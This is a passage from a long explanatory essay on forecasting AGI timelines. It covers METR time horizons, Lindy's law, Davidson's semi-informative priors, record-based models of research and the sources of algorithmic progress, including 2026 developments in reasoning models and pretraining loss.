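Alexander takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting one number would have brought the model close to current expectations. But that number, algorithmic progress, measures what researchers discover. Cotra predicted money and hardware well but research output badly. Her error shows that forecasters who don't name individual discoveries still have to guess their combined effect. Research output may still be predictable, since she had only a few data points from a different kind of AI.

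The corrected date of 2030 also matches present opinion, but no event has yet confirmed it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was too confident because Cotra had entered important quantities as single values, a criticism that does not depend on when AGI arrives. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

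Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method, partly because he expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. He counts only two changes in the trend, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one around 2024, when test-time compute arrived and models began to manage longer tasks. He considers the second too small to undermine Cotra's model, which spans many powers of ten. However, a change of that size matters when forecasting the next three years.

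### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The trend that changed slope in 2024 comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The best models soon solve nearly everything in most benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare models released several years apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) therefore proposed a single scale for all models, the time horizon.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

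The values for the first five models below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The sixth comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | 40 minutes |
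| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days for models since 2023. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included harder tasks and, according to Faisal, found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

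The record supports extrapolation, but the forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. Someone who started from GPT-4's four minutes and applied the 196-day doubling time would have expected a horizon of about six hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached about forty hours. The forecaster would have correctly predicted exponential growth but expected the forty-hour horizon about a year and a half too late. A doubling time of 131 days gives nearly sixty hours, which is closer but too high. METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so small differences mean little.

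Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure is close to the top of her range.

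These numbers have wide margins of error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved most of the hard tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR fits an exponential because it matches the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots to infinity. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Forecasters therefore cannot tell from the past data when the growth will end.

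Other critics doubt that the scale measures much of importance. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the tasks contrived and the sample of human workers small and biased. He draws partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, the agent doesn't deal with other agents, and mistakes seldom carry a large penalty. METR has also found that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

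### Slower growth inside the labs

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam made the most direct challenge to the trend. *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI agents. Naam finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the company's own to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

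For comparison, Naam uses the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's test. Each doubling of that horizon has come with a gain of about five points on the index. His estimates are 33 times longer than the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap is widening.

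The index does not show the slowdown. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, those rates mean a doubling about every four months. Either the benchmarks exaggerate progress in real work, or the measure of real work misses some of that progress.

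Defenders of the trend can explain much of the 33-fold gap. METR's human times are for someone new to the project, and METR had estimated that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this could shrink the gap to three- or fourfold. Even the full gap is about five doublings, so at the latest rate real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at different levels.

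This reply fails if performance on real work improves more slowly, so the disagreement is about the growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures that look more favorable to the defenders. From March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Staff may also have assigned harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

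A rough calculation suggests that both sides could be right. If the typical tasks in those two groups take three and six hours, a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, so it barely grows. Four numbers are too few to settle the matter, and the 80% figures require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. But it is plausible that the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

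On METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a difference in their growth at OpenAI would be a departure from the trend. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Which success rate matters depends on the job. A researcher who can check results easily can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that worked, so 50% is often good enough. An agent doing a month of unsupervised research needs to be right much more often, because each mistake affects the steps that follow.

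## The view that discovery has a rate that depends on effort

Some forecasters estimate the odds that a research breakthrough will come within a given period, mainly from how long and how hard people have been looking. Physicists treat radioactive decay in a similar way. They cannot predict when a particular atom will decay, but they know the chance that it will decay in the next hour.

Forecasters need to know the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The average wait is ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it arrives in the first year and the same chance that it takes more than about 22 years. Even a forecaster who knew the exact rate could not predict the date with much confidence.

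The rate can also change over time. Cook (2012), in *the lindy effect*, points out that people die at a rate that rises with age, atoms decay at a constant rate, and technologies fall out of use at a rate that declines with age, so a technology that has already lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The rate for a discovery could rise or fall. Each year without success is a sign that the problem is hard, which should lower a forecaster's estimate of the rate, but the search may also gain researchers and computers, which should raise it.

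### Lindy's law

Alexander's rule of thumb for dating the next big idea, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is Lindy's law. If s years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one is:

s/(s + t)

This follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between the two breakthroughs. There is then a 50% chance that less than half the gap has passed, which would make the remaining wait longer than the wait so far. There is a 25% chance that more than three quarters has passed, which would make the remaining wait less than a third of the wait so far.

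The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The chance of waiting more than three further years for an idea as big is 9/(9+3), or 75%, so the chance of one within three years is 25%. The same formula gives 50% within nine years and 75% within 27. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates a 25% chance within about five years. He notes that many people expect AGI to take about three to five years even without a new paradigm, so needing a new paradigm would not push AGI into the distant future.

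The formula also allows for very long waits. It gives a 10% chance that the next idea as big as the transformer takes more than 81 years, and if nothing has turned up in nine years, the hazard rate will have halved from about 11% a year. In 1976, nine years after Alexander's date for the multilayer perceptron (an early neural network), the formula would have given the same odds as it does now. The next landmark on his list, modern deep learning, came 34 years later. The formula would have given about a one in five chance of a wait that long, so this example doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the 50% date, 1985, would have been 25 years early.

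Alexander thinks the law gives an upper bound on the wait. He accepts that the easiest discoveries may be gone, but thinks fields usually add enough researchers to keep the gaps between advances about the same length. The field of AI has added researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do some of the work themselves. The law doesn't include any of this evidence, since its only input is the time that has passed.

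### Davidson's model of repeated trials

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, presents a model that can incorporate some of this evidence. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should assign in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

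He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results, so that a short run of failures never implies that success is impossible. After the 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020, this gives one success in 66 trials, or a 1/66 chance for 2021. The yearly chance falls a little with each further failure, and the chance of success at some point in the 16 years to 2036 is 20%.

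Davidson rejects this answer because in 1956, with no failures yet to count, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, even though the research is the same.

His solution is to choose the chance of success on the first trial from evidence about similar projects. He writes this first-trial probability as 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), and the chance of no success in k more trials is:

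(N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for N is 300. With 64 failures and 16 trials to come, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4%. Defining trials as months instead of years hardly changes the answer if the first-trial probability is reduced to match.

Lindy's law is the same formula with N set to 1. A large N is equivalent to adding centuries of earlier failure, so Davidson's isolated forecaster reasons as if the search had already lasted 363 years and would need another 363 to reach even odds of success. The extra information matters because reasoning from age alone works only when age is the main thing anyone knows. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of the model, gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and expects it to stand for about another month, ignoring that buildings usually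 stand for many years.

The forecaster also has to choose how quickly failures should change the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates this with a first-trial probability of 1/100. If the forecaster starts with one imaginary success, a hundred failures cut the chance to 1/200. Starting with ten expresses much more confidence in the original figure, so the same failures cut it only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses one imaginary success, because nobody in 1956 had good grounds for confidence about how hard AGI would be.

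### Where the starting number comes from

Davidson estimates N from four comparisons. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he treats the resulting 1/50 as optimistic and 1/300 as a more cautious estimate. For technologies that transformed work and society, he counts only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and he gets an upper limit of 1/130 after allowing for faster progress in modern times. He also sets a limit of about 1/100 so that the same reasoning, applied to every other ambitious technology, would not predict implausibly many successes. Comparing with mathematical conjectures gives 1/170, but he considers this the least informative of the four.

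He calls all of these arguments weak, and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 9% with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 1.5% with 1/1000.

The model is more useful for working out how much past failure should change an estimate. An optimist who started at 1/50 would have given any 16-year period about a 25% chance, and 64 years of failure would have cut this to 12%. A sceptic who started at 1/1000 would have gone from 1.6% to 1.5%. A long record of failure is therefore a good reason to doubt very high estimates, but it can't justify a very low one. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would take many centuries, or must be relying on evidence about AI itself.

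### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tries counting effort. He uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of progress = δ·L·A^φ

L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The constant δ sets how productive the researchers are, and φ sets how past progress affects new work. If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double technology's percentage growth rate. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while that growth rate stayed roughly constant, so Jones concluded that φ is below 1. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in the total research done so far also has a constant chance of producing it.

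A trial is then a fixed percentage increase in research, so a faster-growing field goes through more trials in a year. American research overall grew by about 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11%, so AI went through roughly two and a half times as many trials each year. This raises both the number of past failures and the number of future chances, and the estimate for 2036 roughly doubles to 8%.

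Davidson makes a similar calculation for the computation used to train the largest AI system. He assumes that 5% more computation is worth as much as 1% more research, that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run then costs $1 billion. His central estimate rises from 8% to 15%. Much of the increase comes from giving half the weight to a late starting date, around when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting the count that late removes most of the failures from it.

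| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| An increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combines these approaches, along with some chance that AGI is impossible, to estimate an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His plausible range for 2036 is 1% to 18%.

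These estimates use no evidence about what AI can do. The person in isolation would count 2021 to 2025 as five more failures, even though ChatGPT and the first reasoning models were released in those years. According to the full report on the Open Philanthropy website, ruling out AGI through 2025 lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. Most people who watched those five years have instead raised their estimates. Davidson advises against relying on the model when researchers can measure how close they are to their goal, as chipmakers could by counting transistors. People who extrapolate scaling laws and time horizons think they can do this for AI, at least roughly. The model is better suited to those who think a missing idea makes such measurements meaningless.

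### Does a first trial exist?

Some critics think that a first-trial probability has no meaning, because most inventions have no clear first trial and early attempts usually have no chance of success. A workshop in ancient Greece could have tried for centuries to make an electric light bulb and failed. By the time Thomas Edison was testing filaments, good vacuum pumps and a supply of electricity existed, and any untested material might have worked. The chance of success was zero for most of history and then rose quickly, so a single figure for every year would be too high for the early years and too low for the later ones. Similarly, the same experiment in reinforcement learning for reasoning had a far better chance of success in 2024 than in 2019.

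Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic, and he also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the constant-chance model's. This is because he treated the number of remaining steps as unknown and allowed that it might be only one.

This is a good answer to the claim that the number is meaningless, because the number can describe the belief of someone who has no idea which years are hopeless, even if it doesn't describe the research of 1957. But the answer works only for someone that ignorant. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a person who sees two of them happen should raise the estimate sharply each time, but Davidson's isolated forecaster never hears about them.

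Another reader, commenting in the forum discussion *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, thought that Laplace's original rule was good enough. The Dartmouth participants were so optimistic, the reader noted, that a 50% chance in the first year may not have seemed absurd. The reader also calculated that Laplace's rule gives about 10% by 2036 if AGI is ruled out until 2028, which is close to Davidson's 8%. But Davidson's estimate roughly halves if he rules out AGI until the end of 2028, so the two methods still differ by more than a factor of two.

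### Trial and error as a search for new records

So far the case for Lindy's law has rested on the assumption that today is a random moment. Trial-and-error research gives a better reason for it. Suppose researchers have run n experiments and plan to run m more. Each is as promising as any other, and no result affects another. One of the n + m experiments will turn out to be the best, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that the researchers have already run it is:

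n/(n + m)

This is also the chance that the next m experiments produce no new best result. It is Lindy's law with experiments in place of years.

*A record-driven growth process* (2008) shows that the hundredth trial sets a new record with probability 1/100 and the thousandth with probability 1/1,000. These probabilities are the same for any distribution of results, whether good outcomes are common or extremely rare. New records quickly become scarce, so a thousand experiments produce seven or eight on average, counting the first, and a million produce only about 14. A lab that ran the same number of experiments every year would have a 9% chance of a new best in its eleventh year and about 5% in its twenty-first.

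Labs have not kept their effort constant, though. If the total number of experiments ever run grows by 50% a year, it is 1.5^t times as large after t years, and the chance of no new record in that time is 1.5^(−t). The chance of a new record is then one in three every year, because the growth in effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of beating the old one.

The average wait is about 2.5 years, and 80% of waits fall between roughly 0.3 and 5.7 years. If the total doubled every year instead, the average wait would be 1.4 years and the range about 0.15 to 3.3 years. Faster growth shortens the wait for the next new best, but the late end of the range is always about 22 times the early end. A company that spends more can expect a shorter wait, but it can't predict the date any more precisely relative to the length of that wait.

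Under these assumptions, the rate depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is. A field that has run ten times as many experiments, with the total growing at the same 50% a year, also has a one in three chance. Davidson's research-based trials work the same way, since each 1% increase in total research counts equally no matter how much came before.

In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modeled research as random search to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose sharply. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a technique is worth patenting only if it beats the best one so far. Jones later applied random search to combinations of existing ideas. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas, so one new idea can give researchers many new combinations to try.

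### When experiments are not equally promising

The statistician Yang tested the record model on the Olympic Games, where each athlete is like an experiment and a growing population supplies more of them. According to *Records in a changing world*, Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8% between Games. Under the model, that growth would give each record about a 7% chance of being broken at any one Games, but records were broken far more often. According to *On the records* (2017), Yang concluded that population growth was not the main reason for the broken records. A later model assumed that athletes also improved steadily from one Games to the next, which can produce new records at a constant rate.

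Research has the same complication. Researchers learn from earlier experiments and have better computers and stronger pretrained models, so a new experiment may be more promising than an old one, and new bests should then come sooner than the formula implies. But researchers also try their most promising ideas first, and rival labs often run nearly the same experiment without knowing it, which should make new bests come later. Nobody has measured the net effect for AI research as a whole, so the 2.5-year average only illustrates how the mathematics works.

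Setting a record also takes much less than a breakthrough. A small change to the training data that raises a score by a tenth of a point is enough. The formula gives the odds that something will beat the current best, but not the size of the improvement or the odds that it will open a new way of improving models.

It may be more natural to think of a breakthrough as a fixed target. Suppose each experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it. A field that runs 1,000 experiments a year then has about a 10% chance each year, and a field that runs 2,000 has nearly 20%. If effort grows exponentially, so does the hazard rate. But nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and each failed experiment makes the lower figure more likely. A forecaster who allows for this uncertainty ends up with something like Davidson's model, where failures lower the estimated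 chance of success per experiment while growing effort provides more chances.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Data on breakthroughs are scarce, but mathematics has many well-defined problems with known starting dates. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled them. Many were still open. Leaving those out would have made conjectures look easier to settle than they are, so the group used a standard statistical method that treats each open conjecture as lasting at least its current age.

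The share of conjectures still open after a given time closely fits a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, or 6% each decade.

Under Lindy's law, a ten-year-old conjecture would have a 50% chance of being resolved in the next decade and a 117-year-old one about 8%, whereas in the AI Impacts data both have about 6%. If the next idea as important as the transformer were like a typical conjecture, its chance of arriving within three years would be under 2%, compared with Alexander's 25%. The lower estimate is probably too low, because a conjecture is one particular problem, whereas many different ideas might advance AI as much as the transformer did. But the more than tenfold gap between the estimates comes entirely from the choice of what to compare AI with.

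The conjecture data come from Wikipedia, which lists conjectures that people remember. The waits could look too short if people are more likely to remember an old conjecture that someone eventually proved, or too long if they remember the hardest ones best. The later part of the record also has few data points. Bergal suggests using the data only as a starting point for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones.

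The apparently constant rate is also a little surprising, because the number of mathematicians has grown enormously. Perhaps mathematicians resolved the easier conjectures early, and the growth of the profession roughly offset the difficulty of those that remained. If so, the 117-year half-life depends on effort continuing to grow much as it did in the past, and would be a poor guide if that growth changed suddenly.

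In the record model, a field whose total number of experiments grows by 50% a year has a 33% chance of a new best result each year. If the field suddenly starts running ten times as many experiments a year, and the extra ones do not simply repeat one another, the chance jumps to 83% in the first year. If effort then goes back to growing by 50% a year from its new level, the chance is 56% in the second year and gradually returns to 33%. Someone who had estimated the rate from the previous decade would be badly wrong just after the jump and about right again several years later.

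At the historical rate, mathematicians would settle one of 20 famous open conjectures about every eight or nine years. In 2026, AI systems settled several within months.

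## Whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones

A forecaster who knows the rate of discovery can predict progress well if it comes from many small discoveries, but badly if it comes from a few large ones. Suppose a lab makes an average of 100 small, independent improvements a year, all about the same size. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or 10. In about two years out of three, the lab makes 90 to 110 improvements, so its yearly progress typically varies by about 10%.

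If progress depends on large advances that arrive at random, one every four years on average, the chance of none in a given four years is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Progress that comes from both small and large advances is still hard to forecast. If each kind supplies half the progress on average, there is a 37% chance that four years bring only about half the usual amount. The small advances may also be less independent than they look, since a shortage of chips or a flaw in the pretrained model could delay all of them at once.

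*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, counts just one major breakthrough, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. It argues that AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough of that size per year. If such breakthroughs arrive at random every two years on average, the chance of four or more in four years is about 14%. This calculation only applies if progress comes in large steps, and one event is far too few to estimate their rate.

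### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how fast the computation needed to reach a given performance falls. They fitted a scaling law that accounted for publication year to more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests, from models published between 2012 and 2023. Their central estimate was that the computation needed halved every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate amounts to a nearly threefold reduction each year.

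Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a similar figure. Estimates based on benchmark scores instead of loss can be much higher. The discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes estimates that the cost of reaching some fixed levels of ability falls 16- to 26-fold a year, though one participant thought this overstated the improvement in algorithms.

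Ho and colleagues fitted a smooth trend, which gives an average rate of progress but doesn't show how many discoveries produced it. One large jump or a hundred small ones could yield the same trend.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to break down the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, such as newer ways of representing word order, and measured how much computation each one saved. Together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated from other papers that the innovations it had not tested added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

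Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they repeated the comparison at several sizes. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before 2017, and the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Most other innovations saved about the same proportion of computation at every size. By extending these results to the largest models, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. At the largest scale, that change and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together accounted for about nine tenths of the gain.

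A lab with a fixed budget can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more, so the balance between size and text matters. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised spending most of any budget increase on size. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, using a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow at roughly the same rate. Labs that followed the older advice had moved further from the best balance as their budgets grew, so correcting the balance saved the most for the largest models.

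The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as computation increases. If the removable loss of two designs falls as C^(−0.06) and C^(−0.05), where C is computation (the exponents are only for illustration), the worse design needs computation proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, to match the better one. The better design's advantage, measured as the ratio of computation needed, therefore grows as C^0.2. It grows 2.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in computation and 16-fold with a millionfold increase.

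A single discovery can produce years of apparently steady progress. Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and labs kept gaining from it each time they trained a larger model. A forecaster in 2018 who had measured the two slopes could have predicted much of that gain. The result also suggests that measured algorithmic progress would slow if labs stopped increasing computation, even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

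These findings are probably the best evidence that a few large steps dominated, but they are extrapolated from small experiments to models many thousands of times larger. About a threefold gain also remains unexplained, and the study covers only published innovations.

### Whether reasoning models bent the curve

In December 2025 Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared a single straight line through the best scores over time with a line that could change slope once. The second line fitted better, with growth rising in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizons also roughly doubled their pace at about the same time, as *METR Time Horizons* points out.

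OpenAI announced o1 five months after that date. A break estimated from a handful of models could easily be wrong by several months, so the timing is only loosely consistent with reasoning models having caused it. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* separates reasoning models from other models. The best scores have risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

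Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on work under such tight limits, which would mean that the acceleration was real but uneven. It also cautions that labs used more computation for each answer, did more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

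The agreement between Epoch AI and METR may be weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that both could share a measurement error, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The size of a point on the index also depends on the statistical model behind it, much as the size of an IQ point does.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index, a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

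| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher, which is nearly two years of progress at the old pace of 8 points a year. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o but improved on it by less than o1 did. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore looks like one large step, though making it work took many smaller choices.

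Progress after that step was much smoother. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, Epoch AI's list of reasoning models has seven new best scores, and none beat the previous one by more than three points. A forecaster starting from o3 could have done well with a straight line, but one starting in early 2024 would have needed to foresee the change in slope.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

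Until 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed for years. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of each model since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% to 40%.

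The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 OpenAI had models with a loss below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws would normally suggest a slowdown.

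One large discovery, such as a network design with a steeper scaling law, could explain the acceleration. So could a much larger training run, or many smaller improvements that reached the same generation of models. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from computing power.

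The loss figures alone cannot fill that gap, because nobody knows how much of the loss can be removed. Suppose loss fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and followed the earlier formula with an exponent of 0.05. If the lowest possible loss were zero, matching that fall through computation alone would take about 30 times more of it. If the lowest possible loss were 0.3, it would take about 200 times more, and at 0.5, about 5,500 times more. A bigger training run and a year of ordinary improvements might supply a 30-fold gain. A 5,500-fold gain that quickly would almost certainly need something new.

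The contrast with earlier years may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for the change, they could understate progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the shape of the graph, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the fall.

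Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft has long had rights to OpenAI's technology, so the two companies may share discoveries. A similar score from an independent lab would be evidence against the idea that OpenAI's gains depended on one secret discovery.

Anthropic's figures suggest that methods mattered more than scale in its recent models. Kaplan said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less. That limit is only about five times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. But the improvement in methods could have come from one large advance or many small ones.

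Outsiders also see only the models that companies choose to announce, so a gap between releases can make a run of small improvements look like one breakthrough. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which is about AI speeding up its own development, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models could be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos, a model from spring 2026. When the internal models are included, the pattern looks like a general acceleration.

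### One research speed or two

Even a perfect record of past gains might not justify extrapolating them. Steven Byrnes objects to forecasts that give all AI research a single "speed", because foundational discoveries and engineering improvements may respond differently to more resources. He places the invention of language-model pretraining near the discovery end of the range, and implementing and debugging a known plan near the engineering end.

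Byrnes's example of a foundational idea is belief propagation, a way to calculate the probabilities of connected facts by passing messages between them. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982. Byrnes points out that it could have run on a 1960s mainframe, or even an abacus, so a lack of computing power did not delay it. He doubts that tireless engineering assistants would have brought it any sooner.

The statistician Radford Neal replied that somebody had found it sooner. Robert Gallager published the same method in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted messages, and Neal and David MacKay recognised the connection only in the 1990s. This partly supports Byrnes, since the idea was available for two decades and nobody working on probability problems picked it up. But it also suggests a way for AI to speed up foundational work, because a system that had read every paper might have noticed the connection.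 Pachocki similarly says that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and he thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027.

Another critic used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to question the distinction between breakthroughs and engineering. Earlier game programs had already used self-play, tree search and the same general type of neural network. AlphaGo's developers combined them, and the result worked surprisingly well. The critic argued that this looks like a breakthrough in retrospect but was skilful engineering at the time. Byrnes agreed that the difference is one of degree, but still thought that AI might help less with work that demands more insight.

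Forecasters who extrapolate from past trends can reply that those trends already include both foundational discovery and engineering, since the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from the transformer as well as years of tuning and debugging. This is a good answer only as long as the two keep contributing in the same proportions, which would change if AI made engineering much faster but barely sped up foundational discovery.

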